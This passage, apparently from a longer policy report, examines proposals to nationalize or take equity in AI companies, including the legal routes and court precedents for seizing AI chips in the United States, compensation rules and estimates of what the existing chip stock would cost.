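President Trump's version is voluntary. On 5 June he confirmed that his administration was discussing a "partnership" in which "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that under the plan OpenAI would donate equity, that the returns might pay for a dividend to households, and that the size of the stakes was unclear. On 10 June Trump said that he would soon invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss it. He argued partly that if people benefit from AI, "they're going to like it better". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government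 May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic as "sitting it out", and a voluntary scheme cannot compel a company to take part.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested a government stake in early 2025. He met Sanders in the first week of June 2026 and told him that he supported public equity but not 50 percent (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026). On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), which would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI presents the idea as a way to give the public a share of the gains from AI. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*,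 2026), and they do not seem to have produced a deal since. According to The Next Web (2026), nobody had settled the voting rights, who would run the fund, or whether Congress would have to approve it.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for taking more than shares. It compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners cannot be trusted with it. This is close to the reasoning behind the 1946 Act, but Ackerman wants to nationalize the companies.

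### The objections

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says he thinks both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing) would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technologies deserve support. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. In the institute's later *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, he adds that companies would spend their time seeking favour in Washington, that politicians could influence AI models' output, and that companies with the government as a shareholder might expect a bailout if the AI boom ends.

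David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, worries more about power than about competition. He wrote on 5 June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a central government AI could censor, watch and reward citizens according to their behaviour. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, also reports that Sacks thinks AI executives brought the proposal on themselves by predicting mass unemployment.

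Sacks's argument is strongest against taking the largest owners' chips, which would put most of the world's AI computing under one government. It is much weaker against a 5 percent stake without special voting rights. Thierer's point about influence applies better to small stakes, but the government already has influence without owning any shares. Six days before the news of the 5 percent offer, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

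A small stake creates a conflict of interest, since the government would own part of a company whose products it might have to hold back. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly argues in The Financial Express that officials would start to care whether the investment pays off. This objection seems to deserve more weight than the warnings about socialism, because it would apply even if the officials were honest and the stake had no votes.

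Critics interviewed by The Center Square expect the Sanders bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill partly guards against this, because a company that moved would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. But it would not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

### Why a stake in a developer is not ownership of chips

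OpenAI rents its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If the government accepted 5 percent of OpenAI, it would own a share of a company that rents most of its computing. Even if it could claim 5 percent of the computing OpenAI rents, that would be about 87,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or half of one percent of the world's working stock.

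The leading developers do not use most of the chips either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of working capacity at the end of 2025. The top five developers, which include xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably used less than half. These shares may rise quickly. If two companies' combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80 percent within five years. A stake in those companies would then cover most of the world's AI work, but still not the hardware.

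A stake also does not guarantee control of the developer. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, but it controls the company through a special class of stock that lets it choose almost the whole board and gives it sole authority over safety and security decisions, according to Fortune (2026). A government with 5 percent of the ordinary shares could not overrule it. The Sanders bill would take half of each company's equity in exact proportion, and it is unclear how that would work for stock designed to let one holder pick the directors.

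### Whether five owners make it simple

Concentrated ownership is a serious objection to the claim that AI chips are harder to nationalize than fissile material. If five companies hold 71 percent of capacity, a government could ignore gamers and universities and deal only with those five. Most of these companies' chips are in large buildings that officials can find.

Such a taking would also affect advanced AI more than one would expect from the 71 percent figure. Four of the five leading developers, all except xAI, do most of their work on chips that these five companies own. The government would own the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, as well as those that Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use. If the aim is to decide who can train the most advanced models over the next year or two, taking chips from these five owners may well be enough.

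About 29 percent of the stock would remain private. That is 4.6 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using. No single owner outside the five had nearly that much, and some of it is in China. But Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. CoreWeave's 850,000 would therefore be enough for many such runs.

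The Commission could safely leave small amounts of material with private users because a few grams of plutonium do not make a bomb. Computing power has no critical mass, so an owner with few chips can still train a model more slowly, train a less capable one, or run a model that somebody else has released. Exempting small holdings of chips would make a partial taking simpler, but it would leave private owners able to do much of what the state had taken over.

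Customers could also move to exempt clouds. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI, so a leading developer already gets part of its computing outside the five. A taking would give other customers a reason to do the same, and would give the exempt clouds, which are already buying quickly, a reason to buy more chips. At 2025 prices, Nvidia's sales to customers other than the hyperscalers in the quarter to October 2026 come to roughly 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

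The number of owners is also a poor measure of how much work each one would be. Unlike the Manhattan District, each hyperscaler has shareholders who would expect payment, and it runs its own products and those of thousands of customers on the same chips. Concentrated ownership makes it much easier to find the chips and transfer title, but the government would still have to pay for them and keep them running.

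## The legal power to take chips and the rules for payment

Five large owners are easier to deal with than thousands, but a government would still need the legal power to take their chips and a rule for how much to pay. Congress granted that power for fissile material in 1946. It has passed no similar law for chips, so a US president who wanted to take them soon would have to rely on older laws or on the presidency's own authority.

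### Whether a president could act alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies kept their title, and their own executives stayed on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure.

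Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

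A president who seized AI chips without a new law would probably have a weaker legal case than Truman had for seizing the steel mills. Truman took temporary possession of mills that were about to close during a war, while nationalizing chips would mean owning them permanently. Congress also created a general power to requisition property in 1950 and let it expire in 1953. A court could read that as a refusal to grant the power, though letting a law expire is weaker evidence of refusal than voting a proposal down.

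Truman could have tried the seizure procedure then in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the government's lawyers described to the Court as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The other seizure law that Black mentioned, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose operator refuses to supply them. The president could use it against a chip factory or a server assembler that turned down a military order. It is poorly suited to taking chips already running in a data centre, because it concerns the production of goods and applies only after a refusal.

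### What the Defense Production Act allows now

When officials talk about compelling AI companies, they most often mention the Defense Production Act. Title II of the original act let the president requisition "materials, property, and facilities for national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953 under amendments made that year, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee. The price controls in Title IV had lapsed two months earlier.

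Three titles of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remain. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as powers over contracts and supplies (Title I), money to expand production (Title III) and general provisions, including the power to gather information (Title VII). Recent uses have mostly involved money. In October 2026, for example, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries.

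Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that could compel a cloud company to act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates its routine use from more doubtful ones. The routine use is a priority order, which puts a government contract for a product the supplier already sells ahead of the supplier's other work. The Defense Department does this all the time. Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". During the Korean War, officials used these powers to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then.

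Allocation could in principle cover computing, since the Act mentions services and facilities as well as materials. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". With AI chips, that would probably be easy to show in a shortage and hard otherwise.

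An example with invented figures helps compare these powers with the payment rules below. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 AI chips and has rented all of them to a drug developer under a three-year contract with two years left. The developer pays $2.00 an hour for each chip, but the market rate has since risen to $2.50. Similar used chips sell for $30,000 each.

If the Defense Department placed a priority order for all 1,000 chips for six months, the cloud company would keep its title and could normally insist on its regular payment terms. The drug developer would have to wait, and it probably couldn't recover its losses from the cloud company, because section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for complying with an order. In an earlier case, McDonnell Douglas delivered about ninety jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because of military work during the Vietnam War. A jury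 awarded Eastern more than $20 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the award and accepted that the Act could protect the manufacturer.

The Act gives the government a fairly good way to get computing time but no way to take ownership of the chips. That may be enough for an official who needs 1,000 chips for six months, but it is less useful for stopping private companies from training a certain kind of model, because the owners would get the chips back when the order ended.

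### The threat against Anthropic, and the December deadline

The government has used the Act on AI companies once and threatened to use it again. In 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII to require reports about training runs, safety tests and model weights, in an executive order that has since been rescinded. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms within days. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes the aim as making Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its AI model, Claude.

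Rozenshtein thinks a demand for Claude on new contract terms would be legally arguable, but an order to retrain the model would be much more doubtful because it comes closer to demanding a product Anthropic doesn't make. A priority order for chip time would avoid that problem because cloud companies already sell chip time.

On 27 February Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its technology (Endrias and Rozenshtein, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, 2026). A federal judge in California later ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. There seems to have been no public Title I order against an AI company since. Rozenshtein points out that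 Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The Act is close to expiring. Congress has renewed it dozens of times, as Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee, but recent extensions have been short. One ran from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) has the draft text, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) lists the extension among the provisions the House approved, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill became law in early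 September.

On 3 December, Senate leaders were still putting together a package to follow the stopgap (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Unless Congress extends the Act by 11 December, most of its powers, including priority orders, will lapse.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 but limit priority orders to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Senate had no companion bill by August. A president can declare a national emergency fairly freely, so the limit would be more of an extra step than a barrier. No one on the committee was proposing to bring back Title II.

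### Emergency economic powers

Presidents also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the Act lets the government block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use it to freeze a foreign company's chips in an American data centre, but that would not give the government title to them. The Act allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners whom the president finds to have taken part. It does not cover an American cloud company renting chips to an American drug developer.

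Courts have also become less willing to find large powers in vague wording. By February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the core of the Trump administration's tariffs under the 1977 Act. Rozenshtein connects that ruling to the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic importance. The power to take ownership of the country's AI chips would surely qualify.

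### The requisition laws of 1940 and 1941

Congress would therefore have to pass a law. Two wartime models fit chips better than the 1946 Act does, because they dealt with goods that private companies owned and used.

The first dates from 10 October 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense* (2000) summarizes it as authority to requisition military and naval materials whose export the law had prohibited or curtailed. The government could take, for its own use, equipment that manufacturers had on hand for foreign customers but could no longer ship.

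AI chips were in this position in April 2025, when the US government required a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. Under a law like the 1940 one, officials could have requisitioned the chips. Such a law would be easy to pass and administer, because it covers unsold goods that no customers depend on, but it would reach only a small part of the installed base.

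The Act of 16 October 1941 was broader, covering military equipment and also the machinery, tools and materials needed to make, service or run it. Before each requisition, the president had to find that the country needed the property for its defence, that the need was too urgent to wait for another source, and that the government had exhausted every other means of getting it on fair terms. An owner who rejected the government's offer received half of it at once and could sue for more. If the government no longer needed the property, the original owner could buy it back at fair value.

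Congress also exempted machinery in actual use that a working factory or business needed to operate. A similar exemption for AI would protect nearly every chip in a commercial data centre, including the 1,000 in the example. Congress dropped the exemption in March 1942, during the war. Peacetime legislators might well want to restore it, since it protects the companies and customers who would complain the most.

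Under both requisition Acts, officials took particular goods for a particular need, while the 1946 Act took a whole class of material, including anything of that class made later. A chip law could take title to a whole class, as the 1946 Act did, and use the 1941 payment procedure. It would have to drop the requirement to exhaust other means first, because a government that had to negotiate with every owner would be buying chips rather than nationalizing them.

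### What counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation and limits takings to "public use", a test that is easy to meet. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public use even though private developers would get some of the land. Taking chips for defence or safety would almost certainly qualify, so a legal fight would be mainly about compensation.

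Older cases on the Takings Clause are mostly about land, but *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) settled that the government's duty to pay also applies to movable goods. Under a marketing programme from the 1940s, the government could require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the Agriculture Department fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of more than $200,000.

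The Court sided with the Hornes. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes a person's car, just as it must when it takes a home. Growers had a right to any money left over after the programme sold the raisins, but the seizure still counted as a taking. By the same reasoning, the government couldn't take a cloud company's chips and give it a share of future rental income instead of compensation. The Court did accept that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have hurt them just as much without being a taking of this kind. That distinction is the legal basis for restricting chips without buying them, which is cheaper.

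*Horne* also bears on Senator Sanders's bill to take half the shares of large AI companies, which Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes as ranging from AI developers to chip makers. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues that seizing the stock would violate the Takings Clause. The bill calls the transfer a tax, and courts don't normally treat taxes as takings. But a taxpayer can raise the money for an ordinary tax in any way, whereas this tax would require a few companies to hand over a specific piece of property, their own stock. Somin seems to have the better argument on that point, though no court has ruled on a tax quite like it. A tax that had to be paid in chips would have the same weakness.

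### How much the owner gets

The basic measure of compensation is market value, which the Court defined in *United States v. Miller* (1943) as what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller. In the example, that is $30 million for the 1,000 chips. The payment is not based on the original purchase price, the chips' value to the government, or the owner's unwillingness to sell.

*Miller* concerned California land that the government needed for a railway line it had to move because of the Shasta Dam. Plans for the dam had raised land prices nearby, and the owners wanted the higher price. The Court held that they couldn't be paid for any increase that came from the project itself if their land had probably been within its scope from the start. The same logic should protect chip owners if news of a nationalization law made chip prices collapse, because paying them the collapsed price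 would be unfair. Congress has written that principle into federal policy on buying land. A chip law should state it too, because that policy is about land and chip prices could move within hours of an announcement.

The landowners in *Miller* also had to repay part of their compensation, because the government had paid them an estimate in advance and the jury set a lower figure. A smaller cloud company could likewise owe money back after spending its advance on new equipment.

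Market value includes foreign demand. In *United States v. New River Collieries* (1923), the Navy had requisitioned the company's coal at a port in Virginia, where exporters were paying more than domestic buyers. The government wanted to pay the domestic price, but the Court awarded the export price because the company could have sold the coal at that price that day. If foreign buyers were paying $36,000 for each chip in the example, the cloud company could claim $36 million, provided it showed that it could lawfully have exported the chips. The prices that smugglers get in China wouldn't count, so export controls reduce what the government would owe.

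Two later cases favour the government. *United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned an old steam tug that the War Shipping Administration requisitioned in New York in 1942, after military demand had pushed up the price of tugs. The government offered $9,000, and a lower court awarded $15,500. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the owner wasn't entitled to the part of the price that the government's own urgent need had created. If a rush of military orders raised the price of the chips from $30,000 to $40,000 each, the cloud company would still get $30 million. But private demand drives most of today's chip prices, so the rule would save the government little unless the government had already become a very large buyer.

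The rule in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) could save the government much more. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that had been holding it in the hope of better prices. The wartime ceiling was 6.63 cents a pound. The owner asked for 22 cents, arguing that pepper would be worth far more once controls ended, and a lower court awarded 15. The Supreme Court held that, unless an owner could prove special hardship, the ceiling price was just compensation because nobody could lawfully have paid more.

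A government could do this with chips by setting a price ceiling of, say, $20,000 each and then taking them at that price. The cloud company would get $20 million. The president can't set a ceiling alone, because the price-control powers in the Defense Production Act have lapsed. Congress would have to set it and show that it was more than a way to pay less for the chips. The wartime controls covered most of the economy, including pepper, for reasons unrelated to requisitions. Judges would have good reason to be suspicious if Congress capped the price of AI chips alone a month before the government took them.

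### Temporary use, and the customer's contract

If the government took the chips for a year and then returned them, it would owe rent. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) concerned a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, that the Army took over in 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the market rent, plus compensation for any lasting loss of customers that the owners could prove.

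In the example, a year's rent at the market rate comes to $21.9 million, minus the cost of electricity and staff if the government pays for them. The old contract rate of $2.00 wouldn't limit the rent. A cloud company's claim for lost customers would be weaker than the laundry's, because a cloud company with other chips could keep operating.

The same reasoning makes a complete nationalization more expensive than a partial one. Courts usually don't award compensation for a business when the government takes only property the business uses, because they assume the owner can buy a replacement and carry on. If the state owned every capable chip, a cloud company couldn't buy replacements, so it would have a strong argument that the government had taken the whole business and should pay for it.

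The drug developer is in the worst position. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steel maker's entire output of plate for the year. The Supreme Court awarded Omnia no compensation for the lost bargain, because the government had taken the steel and had only made the contract impossible to perform.

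The drug developer's bargain is worth fifty cents per chip per hour on 1,000 chips for two years, or nearly $8.8 million, and under *Omnia* the developer would lose all of it. It also usually couldn't claim damages from the cloud company, since contract law tends to excuse a party whom the government prevents from performing. At most it could expect a refund of any prepaid rent.

The drug developer has two possible ways around *Omnia*. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), the government had taken over a company's contract for a ship under construction and replaced it as the buyer. The Court held that the government had to pay for the contract. So if officials told the cloud company to keep performing the contract with the Defense Department as the customer, the drug developer should be paid. The second way depends on the contract's wording. A tenant has a property interest in leased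 land, and a customer who rents 1,000 identified machines might claim something similar, but one who buys a quantity of computing time could not. When the government takes leased land, courts usually value the whole property once and divide the sum between owner and tenant. By that method, the drug developer's $8.8 million would come out of the cloud company's $30 million.

| What the government does | Cloud company | Drug developer |
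|---|---|---|
| Orders computing time ahead of other customers | Its normal rate | Nothing |
| Takes the chips for good | $30 million, or the lawful export or ceiling price | Nothing, unless it leased identified machines |
| Takes the chips for a year | Market rent, $21.9 million before costs | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Takes over the drug developer's contract | Rent from the government | The value of its bargain, about $8.8 million |

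Congress could pay more than the Constitution requires, and it would probably face requests for compensation from many customers who would otherwise get nothing. The largest clouds' customers include hospitals, banks and government departments. Paying them would be a political choice, and it could add a lot to the cost of taking the chips.

### Banning possession without buying

A government that couldn't afford the chips, or didn't want to run them, could prohibit people from keeping them. The 1946 Act contained such a rule for fissionable material. A chip law could ban holdings above some amount of computing capacity and give owners a few months to sell, export or disable the excess.

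Courts have often allowed the government to ban or halt the use of property without paying the owner. When Congress banned stronger beer in 1919, the brewer Jacob Ruppert had stock that had been legal to make. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that the government owed him nothing because it hadn't taken the beer for its own use. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court reached the same result for gold mines that the government had ordered to close during World War II to free up miners and equipment. The government never occupied or operated the mines. An order to switch off AI chips would look much like the mining order, and the owners could still sell the hardware afterwards, which would reduce their loss.

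The recent cases are about guns. California banned possession of magazines that hold more than ten rounds, but owners could alter them, move them out of the state, sell them to a dealer or hand them in. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2021) a federal appeals court held that this was not a physical taking, because owners had choices other than surrender. In 2019 federal officials went further with bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, and required owners to destroy or surrender them. The officials estimated that there were between 280,000 and 520,000 of the devices. Owners lost their claim for payment in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), but on a narrow ground: the ban on machine guns was older than their purchases and, as the government read it, had always covered bump stocks. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2024.

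These rulings would help a government that wanted to ban possession of chips, but less than they first appear to. They concerned beer, gun magazines and bump stocks, which are consumer goods that legislators considered harmful in themselves. AI chips run hospital software and weather forecasts, and their owners have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them with the government's encouragement. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. The first two factors would favour a cloud company if the ban left its chips nearly worthless.

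The ban would also have to leave owners a real alternative to handing over their chips. If they had to give up the chips and the government were the only lawful buyer, it would in effect be taking them, and *Horne* would apply. President Roosevelt's gold order of 1933 came closest to this, requiring Americans to turn in most of their gold coins and bullion for the official price of $20.67 an ounce in paper money. The government raised the price to $35 the following year. A holder of $106,300 in gold certificates sued for the difference and lost in *Nortz v. United States* (1935), because the law would not have let him keep the gold or sell it at the higher price anyway. But gold had an official price, which people received in full, and chips have never had one.

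Restrictions short of a ban carry even less legal risk for the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company shut down access to them, as Masnick (2026) reports. The government did this without taking title to anything or buying anything. For hardware, it could similarly require a licence to operate large clusters, with conditions on what operators train. That requirement would probably survive a takings claim as long as owners could still earn money from most uses.

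A ban or a licence can keep chips out of certain hands, but it doesn't give the government computing power for its own use. If Congress gave every large owner in the country ninety days to sell, the only buyers left would be small owners and foreigners, who are the hardest to supervise.

### Why 1946 raised almost none of these questions

Congress promised just compensation for fissionable material in 1946, but the cases above matter only when a private owner has something to lose. *Horne* protects people whose goods the government takes, but the government already held the plutonium, so the ban on private possession took it from nobody. *Miller* and *New River Collieries* base compensation on what willing buyers would pay, at home or abroad, and there were no such buyers. Even if a university had owned a few grams and found a price for them, *Cors* would have excluded most of the value,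 because almost all the demand came from the government's own weapons programme. No customer had a contract to lose without compensation under *Omnia*, and no business like the Omaha laundry depended on the material.

The private property that the Manhattan Project took was land. In 1943 the War Department cleared farms and small towns at Hanford for the plutonium reactors, and many of the owners went to court for a higher price. In the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, the Supreme Court was deciding what the government owed for a laundry, a tug and a warehouse of pepper. The Commission's uranium and plutonium were worth far more, but seem to have led to no comparable lawsuit.

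## What the existing stock would cost

US courts normally award an owner the market value of what the government takes, but used AI chips have no public price list. A government would have to estimate the bill from what the owners paid, what the chips might resell for, or the rent they could still earn. For all the AI chips in the world at the end of October 2026, the estimates are roughly $725 billion from purchase prices, $545 billion from resale and $1.1 trillion from future rent. Chips on US territory account for perhaps 70 percent of each figure.

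### What the owners paid

Nvidia's accounts are the best place to start. Its fiscal years end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion |
| 2026 | About $194 billion |
| 2027, first three quarters | About $273 billion |
| Total | About $645 billion |

The last two rows are partly estimates. The fiscal 2026 figure adds Epoch AI's $131.4 billion for the first three quarters to $63 billion for the fourth, which is the midpoint between the quarters on either side. The fiscal 2027 figure adds the $89 billion and $107.6 billion that NVIDIA reported for its last two quarters to about $76 billion for the quarter to April, which assumes that data centres provided 93 percent of revenue then too.

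The other makers' chips add much less, because Google and Amazon design their own and get them cheaply:

- **Amazon.** You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, cite an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price 1.4 million of them cost $5.6 billion, and older models bring the total to perhaps $8 billion.
- **AMD.** Its AI chips brought in about $5 billion in 2024 and between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Another quarter like the last one makes about $12 billion in two years.
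- **Google.** Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, sold $8 billion to $8.5 billion of custom AI chips in fiscal 2024, but not all of them to Google. If a TPU costs Google $6,000, somewhere between a Trainium2 and the $10,000 that Microsoft reportedly pays for an AMD MI300X, the 4 million TPUs of 2024 and 2025 cost about $25 billion.

These add up to $45 billion by the end of 2025, and to about $80 billion now if the other makers' sales grew as fast as Nvidia's in 2026. The $80 billion is the least certain number in the calculation. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the 2026 output, which suggests that a year's TPUs would cost more than $100 billion at the price outside buyers pay.

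The $725 billion total includes some things a government might not want to buy. About $110 billion of Nvidia's revenue came from networking equipment, though a large cluster of chips is not much use without it. The total also includes a little software and cloud revenue, sales to foreign buyers, and chips that their owners have since scrapped.

Nvidia's computing revenue leaves out the parts of a server that Dell, Supermicro and other assemblers add. In one breakdown in Epoch AI's data, a complete server with eight H100s is priced 38 percent above its chips. Applying that to Nvidia's computing revenue gives about $740 billion for whole machines, $95 billion more than Nvidia received. With that extra $95 billion and more expensive TPUs, the owners' total cost could be near $900 billion. With cheaper chips from the other makers, it could be $700 billion.

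Owners have also paid different prices for the same hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips cost the hyperscalers about $3.2 million and smaller clouds about $3.5 million. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack of the newer B300s, or up to $55,000 a chip. A flat payment per chip would therefore give some owners a profit and others a loss, while reimbursing each owner's invoice would give more money to those who had bargained badly.

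Most of the money went to Nvidia as gross profit. A B200, the first main Blackwell model, costs about $6,400 to make, and buyers pay $33,000 to $42,000 for the version in most data centres. Nvidia's gross margin was 73 percent a year ago and is about 75 percent now. If it was 73 percent throughout, about $470 billion of the $645 billion was gross profit. The public had paid only the production cost of the plutonium that the Commission took over. Compensation at market value would also reimburse chip owners for Nvidia's margin.

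### How fast chips lose value

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the Commission's stock would lose little value while officials debated it. AI chips do lose value, but the evidence on how quickly is mixed.

Epoch AI assumes a chip lasts three to six years, and the hyperscalers depreciate their servers over five or six years. The price of a new H100 has fallen fairly slowly. Epoch AI's average was about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025, a drop of 17 percent.

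Nvidia's promises to smaller clouds imply a faster decline. Nvidia agrees to rent a cloud company's unsold chips at set prices for about six years, an arrangement lenders call a backstop. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives an illustrative schedule that starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36. If the price falls at a constant rate, that rate is about 18% a year.

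Actual rents rose in 2026. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in spring, according to an index by the company Ornn, and links the jumps to releases of new AI models. Figures from the data firm Silicon Data, in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show that the B200's spot rent rose another 28 percent between May and November. One-year contracts rose 22 percent and two-year contracts 14 percent, so customers who commit for longer seem to expect rents to come down.

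Chip rents may already be falling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour in November and that Anthropic was handing chips back. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the same weeks. A government that announced a taking in the spring could have owed a very different amount if it valued the chips in the autumn.

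| Chip | Hourly rent | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 |
| H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate, the same week |
| H100 | $2.95 | Implied price, 28 November |
| H200 | $6.88 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B200 | $9.52 | Implied price, 28 November |
| B300 | $10.85 | Implied price, 28 November |
| GB300 | About $4.00 | Six-year contract, July 2026 |

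The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The six-year price comes from Nishball and colleagues. GB300s are B300 chips sold together with Nvidia's own processors.

The sources are hard to reconcile. If the B200 rented for $4.95 in April and its price then rose 28 percent, it should rent for about $6.30, not $9.52. The indexes probably measure different kinds of rental, and lawyers for either side could choose the one that favors their client.

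### What the chips would fetch

Rents don't directly measure second-hand prices, as EconoTimes points out. Nishball and colleagues write that lenders lack a good reference for what a used GPU will be worth. Their employer sells such estimates, but lenders act as if they agree, since most lend only when a large company has promised to rent the chips.

One way to estimate the missing prices is to assume that used and new chips sell in proportion to the rent they earn. On 28 November an H100 rented for 27 percent as much as a B300, so if a new B300 costs $43,000, a used H100 should sell for about $11,700. Comparing the H100's $2.74 in October with the GB300's one-year price of $6.75 in July gives a higher ratio, 41 percent, and a value of about $17,500. Buyers paid around $28,000 for an H100 in 2024, so it has probably kept between 40 and 60 percent of its value.

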